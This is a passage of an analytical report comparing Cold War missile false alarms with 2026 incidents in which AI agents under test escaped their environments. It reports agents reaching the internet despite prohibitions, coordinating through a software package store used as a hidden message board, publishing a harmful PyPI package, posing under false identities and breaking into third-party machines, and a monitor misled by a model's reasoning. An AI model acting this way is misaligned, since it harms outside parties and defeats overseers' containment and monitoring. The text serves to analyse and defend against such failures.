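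These statements are consistent if Brown distrusted the computers but trusted the people watching them. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war. They predicted that false alerts would keep occurring and said the country would have to rely on the collective judgement of the people running the system.

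The political scientist Scott Sagan was much less impressed. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the outcome depended on favourable circumstances, and that if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, jumpier officers might have launched bombers, or worse. Sagan also thought the alarms were symptoms of deeper design flaws in the command system, which officials avoided facing by blaming a cheap chip or the wrong tape.

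Sagan drew on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody fully foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. For example, engineers added NORAD's constant line-check message to show that the circuits worked, but when one chip failed, the message became a missile warning.

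Missile warning in 1979 was complex, but warning and launch were not tightly coupled, because several conferences and sceptical officers stood between a false display and a launch. Ariane 501 and the Lion Air aircraft had no comparable checks between the false reading and the machine's response, and both were lost. Perrow's theory therefore fits the machines that acted by themselves better than it fits the missile alarms. The American system was becoming more tightly coupled, however. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching missiles while an attack was still under way. Officers who have to launch before the first warhead lands can't wait for an explosion to confirm the warning.

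The documents give good support to Sagan's complaint that officials were slow to learn. Brown told Carter in November 1979 that a recurrence was no longer possible, but test data entered the live system twice the following March. The day after the second incident, William Perry assured Brown that the test procedures "preclude any false alert", according to his memorandum in the Joint Chiefs of Staff file. He also sent a colleague to NORAD to recommend further fixes. A week later, NORAD's commander wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm. NTI, which campaigns to reduce nuclear risks, says more bluntly than Sagan that after every incident "we deceive ourselves" that better technology and training can solve the problem.

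Brown also left the Soviet Union out of his reassurances. In 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and raise their own alert level in response. An unnamed official said only that he hoped the Soviets had similar safeguards. Marshall Shulman, the State Department adviser who worried about complacency, thought Washington could not really fault Moscow for being concerned. Officers at NORAD could use good judgement to end an American false alarm, but they could not control how the Soviets interpreted bombers starting their engines.

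The question of whether the causes were general or peculiar to NORAD is easier to settle. GAO concluded in 1981 that new procedures and equipment should prevent errors such as those of November 1979 and June 1980. That was a reasonable judgement about those particular faults, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events "have not stopped", according to the summary of its testimony in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. NORAD's computers and those of the other commands still did not process data identically. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without causing alerts.

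So the engineers fixed the faults they knew about, and new ones appeared. The lack of further alerts supports Brown, because it suggests that the command posts became better at handling errors. But similar causes have produced false alarms and other mistakes outside missile warning. Unmarked test data misled financial websites in 2017, and a communications fault helped to set off Nevada's false earthquake alert in 2025.

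### What AI shares with older automation

An AI system that takes in data from sensors, databases and test feeds will also take in their errors. The cases from 2025 and 2026 already include an out-of-date target record at Minab and hacking tests with an open connection to the internet. In both, much of the fault lay with the organisations around the AI. That is a fair objection to blaming the models, but it doesn't weaken the precedent, because in November 1979 NORAD's computers also handled untagged data as they were programmed to.

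Pavel Podvig, writing for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, doubts that AI changes very much. He points out that leaders already make nuclear decisions using computer-processed information, and says it is not necessarily important whether AI did some of the processing. Rautenbach (2022) notes in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that automation and basic AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades. If they are right, AI is less of a new danger, and the old accidents are more relevant to it.

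Machine learning adds one problem that older automation did not have. A machine-learning system learns from examples, and nobody has recorded a mass nuclear attack. Developers could use real missile tests to teach the system what one launch looks like, but they would have to simulate an attack by hundreds of missiles, so the system would learn to recognise simulated attacks. If an untagged exercise like the one of November 1979 reached it by mistake, the exercise might match its training data better than a real attack would.

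Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that an AI system that had learned the prevailing military ideas of the Cold War, and had to decide whether to launch, might have launched nuclear weapons in 1962 or 1983. This is possible, but it depends on which ideas the system learned. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a Soviet procedure that involved much more waiting than many Western accounts assume. After an alarm, the leaders could issue a preliminary command that made a launch physically possible. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of an attack, which it expected to be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to order a launch. An AI system that faithfully followed this procedure would also have waited for confirmation.

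The Brookings scenario also requires someone to give AI the launch decision, which governments have said they will not do. Antony Blinken, when he was US secretary of state, said that AI should not be in the loop for such decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. These commitments do not cover the earlier stages, in which software determines what people see, and every false missile warning arose at those stages. American policy in 2022 went a little further and promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision, but NORAD also had humans in the loop when its false warnings arose.

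### Whether the old checks would still work

Governments publish little about how much they use machine learning in missile warning, so the public debate in 2026 is mostly about what it might do. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that AI can recognise patterns faster than people and might give leaders more time to decide, but might also report an attack when there is none. Rautenbach thinks AI could reduce human error in a crisis, or increase the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

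Officers rejected the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 because they had sensor readings independent of the faulty computer, a few minutes to check them, and enough confidence to call the warnings false. AI could strengthen or weaken each of these safeguards.

The effect on time is the easiest to quantify. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled how long a false alarm takes to resolve. If the average is *y* minutes and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely average. At that average, about 1 percent of false alarms would remain unresolved if leaders had 15 minutes to decide, and 24 percent if they had five.

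If AI halved the average time by gathering evidence faster, the share still unresolved after five minutes would fall to 6 percent. If officers instead needed twice as long because they couldn't tell how the AI reached its assessment, the share would rise to 49 percent. Barrett and his colleagues admit that they assumed the shape of the curve and did not base it on data. Even so, AI could plausibly change the result substantially in either direction. Much would also depend on how leaders used any time they gained, because armed forces that can process warnings faster may decide to respond faster.

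The strongest argument for AI comes from the false alarms that had a known natural or peaceful cause. The moon was due to rise over Norway in October 1960, the satellite that confused Moorestown in 1962 was in a predictable orbit, and Norway had told Russia about its research rocket in 1995. In each case somebody had the explanation or could have calculated it, but the radar operators did not have it at the time. A program that compared each detection with astronomical tables, satellite orbits and launch notices might have supplied it in seconds. The first two checks would not need machine learning, but AI could also check less orderly sources, such as a launch notice in a foreign ministry's inbox.

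This works only if the sources are connected and do not share a fault. At Minab, the note that could have corrected the target record was in a system that wasn't linked to the main database. Two AI systems trained on similar data may fail together, much as Ariane's two guidance units did because they ran the same software. Anthropic's AI monitor had a related weakness when it reviewed the Mythos 5 run. Although it was a separate program, it apparently relied on the claims of the model it was supposed to check.

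It is harder to predict whether people would reject a false AI assessment. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from AI, but they also ignore much correct advice. Podvig thinks that, even in 1980, procedure too easily prevailed over judgement. He suggests that an option such as "I don't trust this thing" on the officers' checklist might have helped. An AI assessment written in fluent, confident prose would probably be harder to distrust than a screen on which the number of missiles jumped from 2 to 200.

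The record therefore supports the claim that past checks "may" work less well with AI, but not a stronger claim. The most reliable check in 1979 and 1980 was a direct feed from the satellites and radars to the command posts. Officers would keep that check if the command posts still received such a feed alongside the AI's assessment, but would lose it if AI processed everything they saw.

### What the alarm counts can show

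Hart and Goldwater's counts are the best public evidence of how well the American system filtered its alarms. Duty officers evaluated 78 possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Over the same eighteen months, there were four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference, the level that would have brought in the president.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes the first-level conference as routine, with NORAD's command director quickly telling the others whether a launch was a threat, so these 147 evaluations should not be counted as 147 near misses. But each was an opportunity for a mistake to reach the president, so it matters how much their record proves.

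If each evaluation has the same chance *p* of leading to a missile attack conference, and the evaluations are independent, the chance that *n* evaluations lead to no such conference is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Barrett and colleagues give yearly totals for 1977 to 1983 that rise from 43 to 255 and add up to 999. Their 1979 total matches the senators'. They apply the same test to nuclear war, treating each year as one trial.

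| What did not happen | Number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A missile attack conference, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 evaluations | 2.0% per evaluation |
| A missile attack conference, 1977 to 1983 | 999 evaluations | 0.3% per evaluation |
| A US–Russian nuclear war caused by a false alarm, 1975 to 2012 | 37 years | 8% per year |

The longer series lowers the upper bound by a factor of almost seven, but it still rules out very little. At about 143 evaluations a year, a 0.3 percent chance that each one leads to a missile attack conference would produce about two conferences every five years. Extending the last row to 2026 lowers its bound only to about 6 percent a year, which would still be a very high risk. These are upper bounds, so the true figures could be far lower. A clean record over a few decades is therefore compatible with both Brown's confidence and Sagan's alarm.

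The bounds are probably too tight because they assume that the evaluations were independent. The evaluations shared computers, procedures and often officers. If a combination of faults would have defeated all of them, a thousand easy alarms would not have revealed it. Most of the evaluations also took place outside a crisis, so they show little about how the same people would have behaved during one.

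### How far to believe one alarm

An officer looking at a warning needs to know how likely that particular alarm is to be real, which depends on the base rate of real attacks. To use invented figures, suppose that a real attack comes once in 10,000 years, a false alarm comes twice a year, and the sensors never miss a real attack. In 10,000 years there would be one real alarm and 20,000 false ones, so any given alarm would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being real.

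Now suppose that a second sensor detects every real attack and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 false alarms. Of the 20,000 false alarms, 20 would also appear on the second sensor, along with the one real attack. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. It remains low, even with two very good sensors, because real attacks are so rare.

In a crisis, an attack is much more likely even before considering the evidence, so the same evidence leads to a very different conclusion. Suppose the rate of attacks during a crisis is 1,000 times as high, or one for every ten years of crisis.

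| Evidence | Chance of a real attack in normal times | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 1 in 20,000 | 5% |
| A second sensor agrees | 5% | 98% |

An officer who saw both sensors report an attack during a crisis would therefore have good reason to believe it, even if it were one of the rare false alarms on which both agreed. The second sensor may also be less reliable in a crisis, as at Moorestown in 1962, when a passing satellite seemed to confirm an attack simulated on a test tape. If the second sensor wrongly confirmed one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms, the probability that the attack was real would fall from 98 percent to 83 percent. If it confirmed one in ten, the probability would fall to 33 percent.

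NORAD took the political situation into account, but crudely. According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two of the three justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence would already be positive, so one false reading from one type of sensor could be enough for such an assessment. On the invented figures, the chance of a real attack would then be only 5 percent. According to a table of procedures that the National Security Archive has published, a medium or high assessment from NORAD immediately moved a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference.

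Blair wrote that NORAD worried about sabotage and that, in a nuclear crisis, it would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign of attack. Under that rule, a broken part could be mistaken for an attack even if it produced no false reports of missiles.

An AI system could weigh such evidence far more carefully than a two-out-of-three rule, but it could also introduce a new mistake. According to War on the Rocks, NORAD assesses satellite and radar data in the context of current intelligence before passing its judgement up the chain of command. If an AI system had already raised its estimate that a report was real because of a crisis, and an officer who did not know this raised it again for the same reason, together they would count the crisis twice. With the invented figures, a single sensor report would then seem 98 percent likely to be real, instead of the correct 5 percent.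 Radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

### An estimate of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues estimated how often a false alarm would cause a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, rather than only setting an upper bound. In their model, each false alarm has some chance of reaching the next level of the American conferences, and if it reaches the president, there is some chance that he orders a launch. In calm periods the model requires signs of attack from both satellites and radar, but in a crisis one type of sensor can be enough.

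| Assumption | Mean risk per year | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

About half of the mean risk comes from crises, although in the model they take up only roughly 14 hours a year on average. The model's most likely rate is one crisis every 50 years, and it assumes each lasts 13 to 30 days.

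The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how likely a leader who has been told of an attack is to launch, because there are almost no cases to base it on. Barrett and colleagues had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which averages 50 percent. They had one case from a calm period, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. Their method turns that one peaceful outcome into an average launch probability of one in three. This is a legitimate way to represent ignorance, but it means that much of the 2 percent reflects a lack of data rather than evidence of danger.

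The model also treats Soviet and Russian procedures as roughly equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet commanders would have waited for explosions, a false alarm alone could hardly have caused a Soviet launch, and the estimate is too high for the Soviet side during the Cold War. It may be more accurate for the present, because since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia. Podvig thinks this may be intended mainly to keep an attacker uncertain.

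In the model, reducing the number of false alarms does not reduce the risk in proportion. This is partly a statistical effect, because fewer past false alarms would mean less evidence that officers can handle them. But something similar could happen in a real command post if AI filtered out nearly all false alarms. Officers would get little practice at rejecting them, and the few that got through would tend to be the most convincing.

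The conclusion that similar failures are likely in ordinary uses of AI hardly depends on precedent any more, because a school, several software companies and possibly a military headquarters have already experienced them. Minab suggests that some can be grave, although AI's part in it is still uncertain. For nuclear war, the record supports the narrower conclusion that false alarms will continue with or without AI, and that most of the danger comes from the rare one that arrives during a crisis, when there is little time and the alarm seems plausible. Nobody has the data to calculate whether AI would make such an alarm more or less dangerous.

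### Survivors and secrets

The record of missile false alarms is skewed by survivorship bias. If a false alarm had caused an all-out nuclear war, there would probably be few people left to investigate it or estimate the risk. Every historian of the subject therefore works in a world where the checks were sufficient, whether they were excellent or lucky. The bias is only partial, since a limited war would have left plenty of witnesses. It also does not apply to airliners or phone alerts, where investigators can study failures as well as near misses.

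Records of those accidents have the opposite bias, because they leave out most errors that people caught. Counting only accidents would exaggerate the risk from AI in the same way.

Secrecy makes the missile record even harder to interpret. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that officials should be "brutally honest internally" but fix the problems "with a minimum of publicity". The public did not learn about the false display of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memorandum in 2012. In 1985, GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting the quarterly modernisation reports Congress had recommended. Barrett and colleagues add that NORAD has chosen not to release its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

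Podvig says documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent, yet he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. The American experience gives him some support. Hart and Goldwater listed the Mount Hebo alarm of October 1979 in their report a year later, but Odom's account of those four or five minutes did not become public until the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). So the list of major alarms may be nearly complete, even though outsiders still can't tell how frightened people were or how often smaller errors occurred.

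AI developers could do better, because their systems leave transcripts that other software can search. Anthropic searched its transcripts for intrusions like those in its hacking tests, so it could report how many it found and how many runs it examined. But it only began looking after OpenAI disclosed an attack of its own.

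## How tests and faults are kept from being taken as real

Between November 1979 and 1981, NORAD changed how it tested its computers and how it sent out warnings. AI developers and evaluators made their own fixes after their models attacked real companies in 2026. Several of these fixes resemble NORAD's and have the same gaps.

### Separate test equipment

The simplest way to keep a simulated attack off a live screen is to run it on a computer that isn't connected to that screen. After the false alert of November 1979, NORAD built a second set of computers in Colorado Springs for this purpose, at a cost of $16 million. GAO called it a functional equivalent of the 427M system and expected it to prevent similar false alerts. According to Hart and Goldwater, the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The facility began work on 29 September 1980.

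A copy of a system can replace the original in only some tests. On 6 March 1980, NORAD was testing its links with other command posts and a satellite ground station in Australia, and a duplicate computer in Colorado Springs would not have had those links. In the case of the June alarms, engineers were looking for an intermittent fault in one chip, and a copy of the system would have had a different, working chip.

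When a test needs the live equipment, the live work can be moved elsewhere first. NORAD switched to a standby computer only after the alarm of 6 June. If it had switched before trying to reproduce the fault, the bomber crews might not have had to start their engines again, as long as the standby did not send its messages through the same multiplexer.

For an AI agent, separation means that the passwords and keys in the test environment don't work on anything real. It also means that staff can't easily confuse the two environments, as the officer in Ontario did when both systems accepted the same log-in. The main drawback, apart from the expense, is that a copy may differ from the original in the one respect that matters, as the software models of Ariane's guidance units did.

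### Labels and provenance

Labels are useful for tests that have to share a live channel. Until June 1980, NORAD's routine line check was an attack warning with zeros for the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD replaced it with a message that gave only the state of the communications system. If a message with a number of missiles went out, an alarm would alert NORAD's own command post.

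The old line check used the same message format that NORAD would use in a real attack, so it could reveal a fault in that format. After the change, the check might arrive perfectly every time even if something was wrong with the real warning message.

Designers also have to decide what the system does with data that has no label. NORAD's software treated it as real, so an unlabelled test tape could be mistaken for an attack. Treating unlabelled data as a test would be worse for a warning system, because a real attack that lost its label would look like a drill. The system could instead display the data as "origin unknown" and have an officer check it against the sensors.

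Marking the real data is safer still. Each sensor could add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the software could refuse to treat anything unsigned as live. This would probably have stopped the tape of November 1979, but it might not have stopped the false data of 6 March 1980, which came through a genuine ground station with a switch in the wrong position. The station might well have signed them.

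Public alerts already carry a label of this kind. The Common Alerting Protocol, an international format for emergency messages, has a field that marks each message as an actual alert, an exercise or a test. But the field records only what the sender chose. The officers in Hawaii and Ontario both chose a live alert, so the field would have marked their mistaken messages as actual for everyone who received them.

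For pictures and video, the best-known scheme is Content Credentials, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. Cameras and editing programs that support it attach a signed record of the file's origin and edits. Screenshots don't preserve this record and many websites remove it, so a missing record is weak evidence of a fake. Network Rail would have learned very little from the lack of one on the picture of the Lancaster bridge, because most genuine pictures from passers-by lack one too. A valid record can show that a particular camera took a picture, but not that the caption is true.

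AI systems make labels harder to preserve because they summarise. If an AI system writes a one-paragraph assessment from ten live reports and one exercise message, the paragraph is new text and has no label unless the designers have the system add one. A cautious rule would give each output the most doubtful label among its inputs and the date of the oldest input it depends on. If Google and the terminal operator had followed such a rule in 2008, traders would have seen that the story about United had no reliable date. But an assessment drawing on hundreds of sources would nearly always carry some warning, and people would soon stop reading the warnings. Labelling each claim instead of the whole document would reduce this problem.

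### Error checks and a view of what goes out

A label doesn't help if a faulty part changes the message after it is labelled. To detect such changes, NORAD added a cyclic redundancy check, designed with help from the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. The sender performs a kind of division on the message and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainder is different.

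A small example shows how this would have caught the false missiles of June 1980. In binary, the digit 0 is 0000 and the digit 2 is 0010, so changing one bit can turn no missiles into two.

1. The sender and receiver agree on a divisor, such as 1011.
2. The sender adds three zeros to the message 0000 and divides by 1011. In this kind of division, subtracting means comparing bits one by one and writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The remainder is 000, so the sender transmits 0000 followed by 000.
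3. A faulty chip changes the message, and 0010 followed by 000 arrives.
4. The receiver takes the message 0010, adds three zeros and divides. The first 1 begins the group 1000, and comparing it with 1011 gives 0011. Bringing down the last zero leaves a remainder of 110.
5. The attached remainder was 000, so the receiver rejects the message.

A three-bit remainder would miss about one in eight random errors, because it has only eight possible values. A 16-bit remainder would miss about one in 65,536.

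Where the sender calculates the remainder matters more than how long the remainder is. If the sender calculated it after the message had passed through the faulty chip, it would divide 0010, attach 110 and transmit a wrong message that passed the check. NORAD therefore also added programs that traced each message through its whole preparation and compared the output with the input. These checks can show only that a message arrived as it was sent, so the simulated attack of November 1979 would have passed, as would the Turkish airliner's height of −8 feet.

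NORAD also installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which its staff had lacked during the June alarms. The equivalent for an AI-assisted decision is a screen that shows the person responsible exactly what the system has sent to everyone else and the data behind it. At Kenwood High School, such a screen could have shown the principal that reviewers had cancelled the alert.

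Noticing a problem does little good if the information doesn't reach the people who need it, as with the analyst's note about the school at Minab. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed its agents using a store of software packages as a message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. The leaders had the store rebuilt and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

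### Confirmation from an independent source

Satellites and radars are good checks on each other because what misleads one may not mislead the other. Sunlight on clouds can look like a rocket's exhaust to a satellite, but it returns no radar echo. A radar can pick up an echo from the moon, which has no exhaust for a satellite to detect.

This check worked in every American alarm that began in a computer, but before June 1980 the rules did not require it before sending crews to their bombers. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC then required the duty officer, under most conditions, to first compare the direct sensor data with what NORAD was sending. The comparison took some of the few minutes the bombers had to escape, which is presumably why it was not required under all conditions.

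A second AI model can check the first, but the check is less reliable if the two share a flaw, as Ariane's guidance units did. Models trained on similar data may share one. Suppose that each of two models answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25 percent of cases. For *n* models, if a shared flaw makes them all wrong in a fraction *c* of cases, and each is otherwise wrong with an independent probability *q*, the chance that all are wrong is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*n*.

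| | Independent errors | A shared flaw in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One model wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Two models both wrong | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| Three models all wrong | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any values. Adding models can reduce the independent errors almost to nothing, but it can't reduce the total below *c*. Agreement among three such models would look like overwhelming evidence but would add very little to agreement between two.

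The hacking tests of 2026 give some reason to think that *c* is not small. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that several companies' models, though trained separately, mistook the same real website for part of the same exercise. They had all received a similar misleading setup, so the common cause may have been the test rather than the training. Either way, somebody relying on their agreement would have been misled.

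A second source is more useful when the first system can't influence it. AISI discovered its incident because a security alarm detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The alarm responded to the traffic, regardless of what the agent had written about its situation. By contrast, the monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 run read the model's reasoning and accepted the mistake in it. Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile because it can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. But a record of network traffic provides more independent evidence, much as radar does when checking a satellite warning.

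Independent sources are expensive, and sometimes none exists. For example, nobody can use a second physical effect to confirm an earthquake warning in the few seconds before the shaking arrives. In such cases, the remaining protection is to limit what people or machines do in response to a single source.

### Who decides, and what they can undo

NORAD judged whether an attack was happening, and other commands controlled the response. Hart and Goldwater asked officials whether to combine the two jobs and found nobody in favour, though they noted little or no formal study of the question. The reason given was that both jobs would have to be done at a moment of enormous tension and needed different kinds of judgement. Separation probably also made sense because SAC would lose its bombers if it believed a true warning too late, which gave it good cause to act on doubtful ones, while NORAD's assessors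 had no bombers to save. The Patriot crew in 2003 had to do both jobs in about a minute, with their own lives at risk.

In an AI-assisted decision, the same principle would mean that the system assessing a situation has no means of acting on it. A separate person or program would use the assessment to decide what to do. The handover takes time, and the safeguard fails if the second party accepts the assessment without checking it, as people in the experiments on automation bias often did.

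People and AI systems can respond before they are sure a warning is real by starting with steps they can undo. SAC started its bombers' engines but could shut them down again, and Network Rail stopped its trains but could restart them. An AI agent could quarantine a file instead of deleting it, or draft a message without sending it. Reversible steps can still carry risks, since a foreign government may see the engines starting and conclude that an attack is coming.

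A second person's approval is the usual safeguard for steps that nobody can undo. After June 1980, NORAD's commander in chief had to release all outgoing warning messages, according to GAO. In AISI's tests in 2026, Mythos 5's harmful code needed a human maintainer's approval, and the maintainer refused. But nobody had to approve the harmful package that the same model published that year on PyPI, where anyone with an account can publish. The package was available for roughly an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, Anthropic reported in July.

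AISI noted that the maintainer's refusal had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier, and that a more capable agent might have succeeded. Requiring approval from two people would add little protection if an agent with false identities, like this one, could pose as one of them. The approver also needs to examine the evidence independently. Omnilert's reviewers approved the picture from Kenwood High School, but their approval only created false confidence.

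### Corrections prepared in advance

Some false messages will get through. Corrections took 38 minutes in Hawaii and 108 minutes in Ontario because staff had to write them and decide who could send them while the public waited. A prepared correction has fixed wording and goes to everyone who received the original message, and the officer on duty can send it without asking permission. It takes little effort to write, but it needs as much protection as the alert itself, because a false "all clear" during a real attack could be worse than a false alarm.

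Withdrawing a false item is not enough if people or systems have already received it. Fifteen systems had run the harmful package by the time PyPI removed it, and Hawaii's cancellation came too late for people who had received the alert. An organisation that uses AI outputs therefore needs a record of who received each one and what they did with it, so that it can correct the copies in use as well as the original.

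It can take much longer to notice a mistake than to write a correction. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the security alarm, but three days after the agents' misbehaviour began. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find out until August. Two of the first three organisations affected by Anthropic's models had not noticed anything until the company told them.

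### Rules for AI agents in tests

The tests in which Claude attacked real companies had relied on a statement in the prompt that there was no internet access, which nobody had checked. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out rules for every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

**Isolation checks.** Before every evaluation, testers should confirm that the environment can't reach the internet. A basic check is to try to contact an outside address from inside the environment and cancel the run if anything answers. Anthropic also wants the model to look for weaknesses and try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. The company wants this done under close supervision and preferably inside a second isolated environment. Such checks are good at finding connections that somebody left open. They are less reliable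 against unknown flaws like the one OpenAI's agents found, since agents in the real test may search for longer than the check did.

The prompt should state restrictions as instructions rather than as facts about the environment. For example, "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies if the network turns out to be open. The prompt should also list which systems the model may attack. Such a list might have prevented Opus 4.7's misunderstanding.

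**Testers can check that each task has a solution.** Agents that can't solve a task in the intended way tend to look for other ways. Before the attack on Hugging Face, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test its agents were taking. OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Removing every unsolved task would make the test useless for measuring progress, so testers need another way to prove that a task can be solved, such as a worked answer from the person who wrote it.

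Tests also need a rule for invented names. Irregular had checked that its fictional company did not share a name with a real one, but missed a little-known website. It now plans to repeat the check before each run, because people register new addresses all the time. Repeating the check would help with the website but not with the PyPI package. Nobody had taken the package's name, so it would have passed any check for overlap, and the model could use it.

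It is safer to use names that nobody else can claim. Internet standards reserve the endings .test, .example and .invalid, as well as some blocks of IP addresses, so that no real site can have them. A model can tell from an ending like .invalid that it is in a test, which may change how it behaves. Testers who want realism can instead register ordinary-looking addresses and package names and keep control of them.

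The remaining rule is to stop and ask when the evidence contradicts the briefing. If an agent has read "no internet access" and then reaches a public website, at least one thing it was told is wrong, and it can't tell which others are. Reminders worked best on Mythos 5 immediately before the harmful action, so it may be best to attach the rule to the tool and pause the run at the first connection to an unlisted address. Somebody has to be available to answer, which is awkward in a 30-hour test, and a run that gets no answer would have to end. Testers would lose some legitimate runs and might underestimate what the model can do.

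### What changed after the summer of 2026

Most of the repairs came between August and October. OpenAI had announced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity" on the day it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported part of that cost. UK AISI described its own changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

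| Organisation | Main changes | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A program that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person; rules for outside testers | Paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier training environments for several weeks |
| OpenAI | More isolated test environments, less internet access, more computing power for monitoring | Paused some training for two weeks |
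| Irregular | Repeated name checks, more manual review, a team to challenge its own assumptions | Each round of testing usually has to finish in 48 to 72 hours |
| AISI | Tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, redesigned tests | Highest-risk tests stopped for about two months |
| US agencies | Ten practices, from technical controls to public disclosure | Voluntary |

The developers and evaluators still have to settle how much internet access a realistic test needs. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Yet Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate the danger. AISI will require its staff to justify internet access each time, where previously it was standard in this kind of test. That seems reasonable, since many tests need only a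 few downloads, which testers can supply in advance.

The American document covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break "explicit or implicit" limits set by its operator. Including implicit limits matters because the prompts in Anthropic's incidents set no explicit limits on where to look. One of the ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming work. OpenAI's experience in July supports this practice, since the agents were back on the internet within days of the first repair. The agencies also recommend notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but a developer that does neither breaks no rule. Australia's government has also published guidance, titled *Securing AI testing environments*.

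Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when it replayed the incidents. That is encouraging, but the company designed the monitors after studying those incidents, and the next failure may look different. It has also added a pre-release test in which the environment is misconfigured and the only solution lies outside the permitted systems. None of its earlier tests had combined those conditions.

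### New failures and ignored alarms

Perrow's objection that safeguards can themselves cause failures applies to all of this. The repairs after June 1980 included bypasses around an unreliable display system and a 20-year-old routing device, both of which then had to be maintained too. Five years later, GAO found that software changes were still difficult because the system did not keep its functions separate.

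The objection that safeguards add complexity is much weaker against safeguards that remove something. Closing an internet connection or removing the live option from a training menu leaves fewer ways for a test to go wrong. Designing a line check so that it can't be mistaken for a warning doesn't make it more complicated. Monitors, backup models and approval steps do add complexity, so there is a good case for trying removal first.

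Monitors also raise false alarms, which can lead people to ignore the true ones. Hacking tests are especially hard to monitor because the models are supposed to attack things. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate actions in its tests, while real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even a much better monitor, one that caught every incident and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of harmless runs, would raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 runs for one real incident.

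Anthropic's automated monitors have flagged flawed environments during training, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In response, Anthropic made flags harder to dismiss. That may help, but it also makes each false alarm more work for reviewers, and reducing the number of false alarms would be a better remedy. Telling the monitor which systems are in scope, as Anthropic now requires, should help considerably, because a connection to an address outside that scope is a much clearer sign of trouble than one attack among many in a test.

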